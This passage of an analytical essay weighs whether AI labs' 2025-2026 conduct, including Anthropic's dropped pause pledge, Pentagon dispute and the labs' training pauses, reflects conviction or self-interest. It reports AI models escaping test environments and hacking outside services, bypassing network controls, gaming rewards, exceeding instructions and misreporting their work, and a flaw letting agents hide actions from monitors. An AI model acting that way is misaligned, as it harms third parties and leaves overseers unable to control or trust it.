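A third group, Guardrails Alliance, was less friendly to the industry. This super PAC, which Democratic organisers founded and technology workers support, launched in June and campaigned for AI safety and workers' rights and against AI billionaires. It spent more than $1 million opposing each of two candidates, Jimmy Gomez in California and Aaron Flint in Montana, and both lost. Its mix of causes resembles that of the coalition against preemption more than that of Public First. At the end of June it held nearly $400,000,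 while Leading the Future's main committee held $31.5 million.

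## Anthropic: revenue refused and a pledge withdrawn

Anthropic is the hardest case to place in either camp because it builds some of the world's most capable models and has also given $40 million to a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws. In 2025 and 2026 it turned away customers worth hundreds of millions of dollars and defied the Pentagon, but it also withdrew the promise behind much of its reputation for caution.

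### “Essentially an EA company”

Seven people from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Religion News Service reported that many of the founders had ties to effective altruism and left OpenAI because they thought it was not focused enough on safety. Early investors from the same circles included Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also helped to found Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder now called Coefficient Giving. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts FTX's stake at about 8 percent before the bankruptcy estate sold it in 2024.

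Torres calls Anthropic “essentially an EA company”. That is fair to its founders and earliest backers but less accurate about its present owners, since Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But Amazon and Google received shares without votes, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The seven founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, so their beliefs matter more than what the largest investors want.

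Their conduct has three plausible explanations. They may sincerely think that somebody will build superintelligence, so careful people should be at the frontier. They may be cautious for commercial reasons, because caution attracts business customers and researchers. Or, as Torres thinks, they may want the same future as the accelerationists but prefer to reach it safely. Anthropic's sacrifices, like those of individuals, can help show whether the motive is conviction or commercial interest, but they can hardly refute the claim that both sides want the same future.

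### Chinese-controlled customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries it doesn't serve. It already refused to sell in China, but the new rule also covered subsidiaries abroad. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in February 2026 that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. Outsiders can't check this figure. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. A loss of $300 million would be about 6.5 percent of that.

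This is a lot of revenue for a young company to refuse, but Anthropic had selfish reasons too. A customer can use Claude's answers to train a competing model, so some of the Chinese firms were also rivals. The ban also suited Anthropic because it was asking Washington for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

The ban is modest evidence that Anthropic will give up money for a principle, but even if it was completely sincere, we can infer little from it about Anthropic's views on extinction. An executive who worried only about Chinese military power and thought superintelligence was a fantasy could have made the same decision and given up the same revenue.

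If the company hoped for goodwill in Washington in return, the goodwill ran out within six months.

### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that Anthropic objected to two of these uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was willing to supply the military for other purposes. The Pentagon replied that the restrictions were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered Anthropic's concerns.

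A contract worth up to $200 million was at stake, and the government threatened much more. When the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and he formally did so on 3 March. The designation allows the Pentagon to bar a company's products from Pentagon systems and from the work contractors do for the Pentagon. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* describes its use against Anthropic as almost unprecedented, because the government normally applies it to adversaries such as China.

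Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. xAI also accepted the Pentagon's demands. Companies in much the same business thus faced much the same demand and made different choices, which allows a comparison that individual resignations usually don't.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. It won in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it, which was hard to reconcile with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

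On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic, upholding the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during combat, whether or not its maker meant any harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required bad intent.

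In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless Anthropic wins, contractors who use Claude in federal work will run a legal risk, and some may stop using Claude to avoid it.

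### What the refusal cost

Nobody has published a reliable figure for what Anthropic lost. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* said that the ban could mean billions in lost revenue. But Lin's order in March limited the damage by letting other agencies keep using Claude, and the business grew very quickly throughout the dispute. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The Tech Portal reports $16.96 billion for the third quarter, 47 percent more than in the second. Together these figures imply revenue of about $4.8 billion, $11.5 billion and $17 billion in the first three quarters of 2026.

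Other customers therefore more than replaced whatever business the Pentagon took away, though not necessarily because of the refusal. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to models that users disliked and an impressive new model from OpenAI, which suggests that customers choose mainly on quality. A stand against surveillance may have helped Anthropic more with recruits than with customers. OpenAI employees warned their managers in 2026 that an unpopular political connection could drive people to Anthropic, so they at least thought a company's reputation affected where researchers worked. There is no count of researchers who joined Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute.

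Anthropic's later growth matters less than what it could foresee in February. It could expect to lose the contract and to make an enemy of the president in the year it hoped to sell shares to the public. It could also expect admiration, but could not know how valuable that would be. Suppose a company that believed in its limits would have refused half the time, and a company that cared only about profit would have refused a fifth of the time, to avoid damaging its brand by giving in publicly. Refusal would then be 2.5 times as likely from the company that believed in its limits. The ratio would be higher if Anthropic had not built its brand on caution, which gave it more to lose by giving in than OpenAI or xAI had.

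For Torres's claim the ratio is again about 1, because the exception for dangerous technologies already covers AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out safeguards the company had to have in place before it trained or released models above certain levels of capability. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would stop until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

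The promise to stop lasted until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it with a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer had to pause unless it held a significant lead over its competitors.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's main argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, “the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace”, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense “if competitors are blazing ahead”.

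Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in 2025, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected people to be upset at losing what he called a "binding ourselves to the mast" vibe, a reference to Ulysses and the Sirens. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. GovAI thought that, on balance, being honest about constraints was better than making commitments Anthropic would not follow, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

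The critics' best reply comes from a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He recalled many conversations about whether Anthropic had broken a vaguer promise not to advance the state of the art. In almost every one, employees had told him that the scaling policy was different because it was an explicit commitment, and that he should hold the company to it. If he remembers correctly, the escape clause in the text is a poor defence. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), also treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises.

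Yudkowsky said he did not feel betrayed because he had never believed in the policy, and he asked others to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong then reasonably asked where he had called it that before the event.

Anthropic's reasoning doesn't explain why it withdrew the pledge when it did, because it also had competitors in 2023 and a lone pause would have been just as futile then. The main change by 2026 was the cost of stopping, which presumably rose with Anthropic's revenue. That revenue grew more than thirteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The interest account and the mood-only version both predict that a promise will lapse when it becomes expensive.

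But sincere founders might also have withdrawn the pledge. If they started Anthropic because they thought careful people had to be at the frontier, a pause that lost them their place there would defeat the company's purpose, and it was strange to promise one at all.

The timing helps to separate the two explanations. Anthropic dropped the promise on a Tuesday, and Hegseth announced the designation that Friday. The company gave up a commitment that might have made it fall behind the frontier, but kept one that lost it only customers and political favour. A company concerned only with revenue should have found both inconvenient. This makes most sense if the founders care about money but care more about staying at the frontier. It is harder to tell whether they want to be there to protect humanity or because they enjoy competing.

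### Why a promise that its maker can rewrite binds weakly

A company that has promised to pause can avoid pausing in two ways, by breaking the promise as it stands or by changing it first. Let *g* be what the pause would cost the company, *b* the penalty for breaking the promise, and *a* the penalty for amending it. The promise will hold only if

*g* < min(*a*, *b*)

In words, pausing has to be cheaper than the cheapest way out.

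Suppose that a pause would cost the company $10 billion, and that openly breaking the pledge would cost it $15 billion in lost customers, departing staff and lawsuits. With only those two options, it would pause. If it could instead rewrite the pledge and publish a thoughtful explanation, at a cost of $1 billion in reputation, it would do that and save $9 billion. The $15 billion penalty would then have no effect on its decision. These amounts are invented, but judging by Anthropic's revenue in the months after it amended its pledge, customers hardly punished it.

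Like safety advocates, the Pentagon worried that Anthropic would change its own rules, though it feared that the company would tighten them rather than loosen them. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a “very real prospect of new red lines”.

A stronger promise would make *a* larger, and the simplest way to strengthen one is to give someone else a veto over amendments. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could hold that veto. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. In April 2026 Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, but those powers are not a veto over the policy. Mowshowitz also concludes from the company's filings that the founders and employees, acting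 together, can overrule the Trust.

Requiring a year's delay before changes took effect would also help, because the company could not rewrite a promise as soon as it became inconvenient. Anthropic has instead revised its policy often, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Some of these revisions were minor or added oversight, but outsiders cannot rely much on a policy that changes every few weeks.

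Even then, someone independent would have to decide when the conditions for a pause had been met, because a company that judges its own safeguards can always find them adequate. The penalty would also have to exceed what the company would lose by pausing. A contract could require it to forfeit, say, $15 billion to an outside body if it failed to pause, but few boards would sign one.

None of this answers Anthropic's argument that pausing alone is pointless. A binding promise to stop if named competitors also stopped would address it. A law that applied to all of them would have the same effect and carry real penalties, so Anthropic's political donations and hesitant support for SB 1047 fit its reasoning better than the original pledge did. The company did halt some riskier training for several weeks in 2026, but this voluntary pause does not show that it was bound to stop.

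### The share sale

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that this valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and that the share price was $87.64 on 23 November.

On the first day of trading, Amodei promised in a message that Anthropic would “pace the training and deployment of AI systems” for as long as safety required and would not bend to business or political pressure (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This is close to the promise that version 3.0 had dropped nine months earlier, but it has no stated conditions and no penalty. It is also hard to reconcile with the S-1, Anthropic's disclosure to investors. Mowshowitz reads that document as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the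 company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

Because the founders hold a majority of the votes, ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to abandon a pause. If it doesn't pause, the decision will have been the founders' own.

Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers bind it more tightly. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Many of these contracts can't be cancelled. They are self-binding commitments in the full sense, because Anthropic can't rewrite them alone and the other parties can sue. For now, it could honour them and still pause training. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79.4 billion more from the share sale, which together would cover the first year's payments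 three times over. Anthropic would also keep earning revenue from its existing models during a pause. But most of the $895.4 billion falls due later, and the company would struggle to pay it if it never built a better model.

The S-1 is some evidence against the shared-function version of the thesis. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing warns investors of “catastrophic or existential risks to humanity”. This is poor evidence of belief, because companies list every conceivable risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. It is more telling that Mowshowitz found the danger mentioned only briefly, in a document written to make Anthropic sound as normal as possible. If talk of extinction helped sell shares, Anthropic would have had reason to include more of it in the filing for a record share sale.

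Torres could find support in the same document. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is for AI to help build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Most accelerationists would applaud this kind of work, and MIRI wants to ban it. In his message to investors, Amodei also recalled that his father had died of a disease that later became curable. Accelerationists make the same point when they argue that delay kills people. Amodei warned about losing control of AI in the same message, and his outlook seems to include both concerns.

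### Eighty percent of a fortune

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. Amodei described the pledge in a January 2026 essay that warned of wealth concentrated enough to “break society”. Each founder holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, the seven pledges together were worth $112 billion.

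Very little of this money can have reached anyone yet. The S-1 calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They also agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that at least one founder was expected to donate within weeks to a government savings programme for children. The company's own donations are separate. It has promised $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits, for example, and Canelakes reported that the first $500,000 had been distributed by late November.

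A founder who kept the pledge and gave away 80 percent would still have about $4 billion at the offer price. The founder would also keep a say in the company. According to Sataua, founders stay in the group that controls the special share as long as they keep 2 percent of their stock. Keeping the pledge would therefore be strong evidence against greed, but it would not show that a founder was indifferent to power.

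Moskovitz has already gone further than the founders' pledge. A spokesperson told the New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The nonprofit's name is not public, but a completed gift is harder to take back than a pledge.

The founders' pledges are as easy to rewrite as the scaling policy was. But they will be a clearer test of commitment, because giving money away wouldn't put the founders behind their competitors, so they couldn't blame competition if they withdrew the pledges.

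## From the 2023 pause letter to the training pauses of 2026

In 2023 more than a thousand people signed a letter asking for a pause, but no leading laboratory paused. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but by the end of that year both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training.

### Signing in 2023

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to make the pause public and verifiable. It quoted OpenAI's own suggestion that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and said that point had come. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the letter did not ask anyone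 to stop AI research in general or to withdraw existing products.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. They gave up almost nothing by signing. The pause covered only systems beyond GPT-4, so it would have hurt OpenAI most, and the heads of companies behind OpenAI could hope to catch up. A competitor therefore had equally good reason to sign whether out of fear of AI or envy of OpenAI.

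Musk had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter, and he announced the company in July, during the proposed six-month pause. He didn't break the letter's terms, since xAI released its first model in November, after the pause would have ended, and the model was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own test results. But he had asked the leader to stop while he assembled a team to overtake it. He may have thought, like Anthropic's founders, that someone careful ought to be at the frontier. We can't infer his motive from his signature, because he would have gained from a pause whether or not he was worried.

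In September 2026, Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as only the second leading laboratory to reveal that it had paused advanced training. OpenAI had revealed its pause a few weeks earlier.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the software company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, according to its 18 August account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage, a model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

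The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. The other reason for caution was Astra, its next model. On 7 August OpenAI had told Axios it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

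OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. It did estimate that the new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Quek would call this an installment cost, because OpenAI has to keep paying it after public attention to the pause has faded. It is therefore better evidence of commitment than the two-week pause was, as long as the monitoring works and OpenAI keeps it running. There is some reason to doubt that the monitoring works. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

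In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it disclosed that it had suspended cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and one had misbehaved on the live internet during a British government test. By the end of August, the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review.

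Anthropic also disclosed earlier interruptions. In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the environments for repair. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported these transfers alongside the response to the summer's incidents. But by Anthropic's account the effort behind the transfers began in April, and most of the teams had met their security targets by early summer, before the company knew of the incidents.

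### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the company's network controls and used it to reach a public chatbot. After getting the chatbot to confirm that the capital of France is Paris, the model sent 18 more questions, most of them about its assigned task. The run did not stop automatically, so staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

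OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported. It also permanently abandoned the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. Fixing the network gap didn't require abandoning the model, but OpenAI has not said how much it had spent on it.

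OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again in future. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October. A competitor that wanted to match the pause could have stopped training for three weeks longer than OpenAI did, which illustrates why the 2023 letter had asked for a verifiable pause.

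OpenAI's two general halts lasted 25 days in total, about a seventh of the six months the letter had proposed. The company later said the September halt had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), but again gave no figure.

OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the model, which was not the one involved in the September incident. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had sometimes exceeded its instructions without checking with the user and inaccurately described what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After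 Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, so shelving GPT-6.1 cost whatever extra sales it would have brought in over two and a half to seven weeks. Some of those sales might not have lasted, because businesses don't want to pay for an AI agent that misreports its work. A company unconcerned about catastrophic risk might therefore also have held the model back.

### Anthropic delays its next model

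On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research runs continued, and Amodei conceded that they would make up some of the lost time (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

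Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion in revenue every six weeks. If the new model would have raised that by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost roughly $1.6 billion in revenue. The one-fifth increase is hypothetical, and the true cost depends mostly on whether customers leave for a competitor during the delay.

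Chinese companies may be less of a threat in this respect than American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six or seven months behind American companies, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they couldn't learn from American models. If all the American companies slowed down, the Chinese would have less to copy. But this does little to help Anthropic when it slows down alone, because OpenAI is still advancing.

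| Pause | What stopped | How long | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | One reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Over |
| Anthropic, summer | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Up to several weeks | Mostly over by 31 August |
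| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Over since 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Permanently | Replaced on 17 November |
| Anthropic, next model | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Still in force |

### What the signatories of 2026 promised

In the same period as these pauses, people in the industry also signed and endorsed calls for a general slowdown. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, pointed out on 19 August that the laboratories had no formal agreement to slow down. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" didn't create one. Many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders signed the letter, which asked for greater coordination but did not commit them to any action. They also risked little at work by signing, since Anthropic publicly said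 it wanted "coordinated pacing as soon as possible".

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, made one firm commitment, that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same, while Musk posted "Dario is right". Musk's post did not commit xAI to anything, so endorsing the essay required as little of him as signing the pause letter had in 2023.

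Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. But he also said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Musk, by contrast, had endorsed the principle of slowing down together but had not accepted a delay himself.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Days earlier, he had said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Since Amodei and Zuckerberg could both sign the accord, a company's signature is not evidence of which side of their disagreement it is on.

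The most detailed proposals came on 30 November. In the second part of his essay, Amodei called for a federal law that would limit how far AI could improve itself, stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards, and let regulators block dangerous models. Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours by proposing a flexible limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could be. They also promised to publish a measure of each model's ability to predict text, although OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate it differently. UA.News noted that Altman and Brockman did not say what role governments should play or what should happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

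If Congress adopted Amodei's proposal, it would bind Anthropic far more tightly than anything the company has promised. For now, both companies can drop their commitments as easily as Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

### Explaining the pauses

The security incidents are enough to explain OpenAI's pauses in the summer and September. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said the Hugging Face attack had changed how the laboratories thought about scaling up safely. OpenAI stopped the kinds of work that could lead to another break-in, repaired its systems and then resumed. Any company whose software had just attacked a third party would have had to do something similar, whatever it believed about the risk of extinction.

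A company that feared lawsuits and regulation would behave in nearly the same way. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and any of them could sue. By August the White House was also considering a plan to vet frontier models before their release. Trump's remark about brakes should have eased any fear of a federal crackdown, and OpenAI continued its September pause after he made it. But the pause lasted only a few more days, and courts and state governments were still a threat, so the remark is a poor test of OpenAI's motives.

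Anthropic's behaviour before July is more informative. It discarded training in February and froze its environments in April, before the incidents came to light, and kept both decisions quiet until August, so neither an attack nor public pressure can explain them. Sincere concern about misaligned models would explain both decisions, but so would ordinary quality control, since a model that games its rewards also does worse work for customers.

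The November delay is the best evidence of conviction, because Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it and postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a more capable model. It also acted alone, after arguing in February that pausing alone was futile. If a company that feared its own technology would do this 30 percent of the time, and a company that cared only about profit 10 percent of the time, the delay favours conviction by 3 to 1. I would not go higher, because only Anthropic knows whether it could have started in November. A laboratory that was waiting for chips or data anyway could have called the wait a safety measure without giving anything up.

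The suspicion that the companies want an advantage over rivals applies better to the laws they ask for than to the pauses. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. OpenAI gave such critics some support in the weeks of its first pause, when it used its policy newsletter to ask California to require monitoring during training and evaluation. OpenAI had just built a monitoring system, so it had already done much of the work of complying. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, answers the general charge by arguing that industries usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas this debate is taking place in public before voters who distrust the companies.

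Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, suggests a financial motive for slowing down. Each new model costs far more than the last, so a slower race would help investors see how the companies will turn a profit. This motive would explain only a slowdown that every company joins. Competitors who agree to restrict output may be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Both sincere and self-interested companies therefore have a reason to want legislation.

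Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors evidently weren't alarmed, but the rise doesn't show that they welcomed the delay, because a broker also recommended the shares and an index added them that day.

### OpenAI and the two camps

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and Brockman had given $25 million to a network fighting strict AI laws, so many people would count the company as accelerationist. Yet it paused twice, discarded a model, shelved another, and published a call for limits on superintelligence that Brockman co-wrote. Either OpenAI was never fully accelerationist, or its leaders changed their minds when their own agents began breaking into other people's computers. Both explanations suggest that much of the disagreement is about facts, as the shared-vision version and the milder form of the real-divide account predict. If accelerationists expect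 catastrophe to be very unlikely, a frightening incident should change some of their minds.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that new models need, rejected the calls for a slowdown. Self-interest could explain his position as easily as it could explain Brockman's donations. The industry itself is now divided over pace, with Amodei and Altman on one side and Huang and Zuckerberg on the other.

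The pauses are slight evidence against the mood-only version, because Anthropic had let its promise lapse and still accepted a costly delay that it had not promised. They don't count against the shared-function version, because the industry as a whole lost very little.

The 2026 training pauses fit well with the vision that Torres says both camps share. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future to build it, which is close to MIRI's long-run position. In practice, they differ over who decides when work can continue. MIRI wants governments to keep the laboratories shut until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely, whereas OpenAI decided for itself after 11 days that it was safe to resume training.

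## How consistent each side has been across issues

OpenAI opposed a California safety law in 2024 but asked Congress for a mandatory national one in 2026, so its position in one year did not predict its position in the other. Political scientists have long studied how well a stance on one issue predicts stances on others. Their methods can be applied to AI policy, although the public record is thin.

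### What holds a set of opinions together

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Philip Converse (1964) used "constraint" to mean how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes can predict the others. For example, an American who opposed expanding Social Security probably also opposed federal aid to education and steeply progressive income taxes. Constraint is a matter of degree, and researchers can average it over a group.

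Converse also described a dynamic kind of constraint. Suppose a voter likes a policy and a party that supports it, and the party then turns against the policy. The voter can give up either the party or the policy, and the one the voter keeps is the more "central" belief.

Torres claims that the two camps differ mainly about risk. Someone who comes to believe that AGI is dangerous can give up their opposition to regulation, or keep it and trust competition to contain the danger. Safety advocates such as Yudkowsky gave it up, but according to Truthdig, most accelerationists would keep it. If they mean this, the camps would still disagree about regulation after agreeing about the risk, because dislike of government is more central to accelerationists than to safety advocates. However, the accelerationists are describing what they would do in a situation they don't expect to face.

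Converse thought that logic does little to hold most belief systems together. He pointed to the Shakers, a religious community that withdrew from the world and wore plain dress. Visitors who knew the Amish expected the Shakers to hate new technology, but the Shakers prized it and invented a prototype of the washing machine. It would be the same mistake to infer from safety advocates' fear of AI that they dislike technology.

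Social position does much more to explain why opinions go together. People in the same position often hold the same set of opinions because those opinions suit their interests, and somebody then works out a principled argument for why the opinions belong together. Converse compared this to a spurious correlation, in which two things go together only because a third causes both. A company's positions may therefore be perfectly consistent because it has a coherent ideology or because they all protect the same source of income.

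### A simple measure, worked by hand

In the 1940s, the social scientist Louis Guttman devised a way to measure one kind of consistency. It applies to questions that run from easiest to hardest to agree with, so that anyone who says yes to a hard one should also say yes to the easier ones. For example, a group that wants to halt AI training should have no objection to making companies publish safety reports.

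The coefficient of reproducibility shows how closely a set of answers follows this pattern. Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, gives the formula:

coefficient of reproducibility = 1 − errors / total responses

Take five imaginary groups and three proposals, with the easiest to support on the left.

| Group | Safety reports | Outside audits | Halt to training |
|---|---|---|---|
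| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | No |
| D | Yes | No | No |
| E | No | Yes | No |

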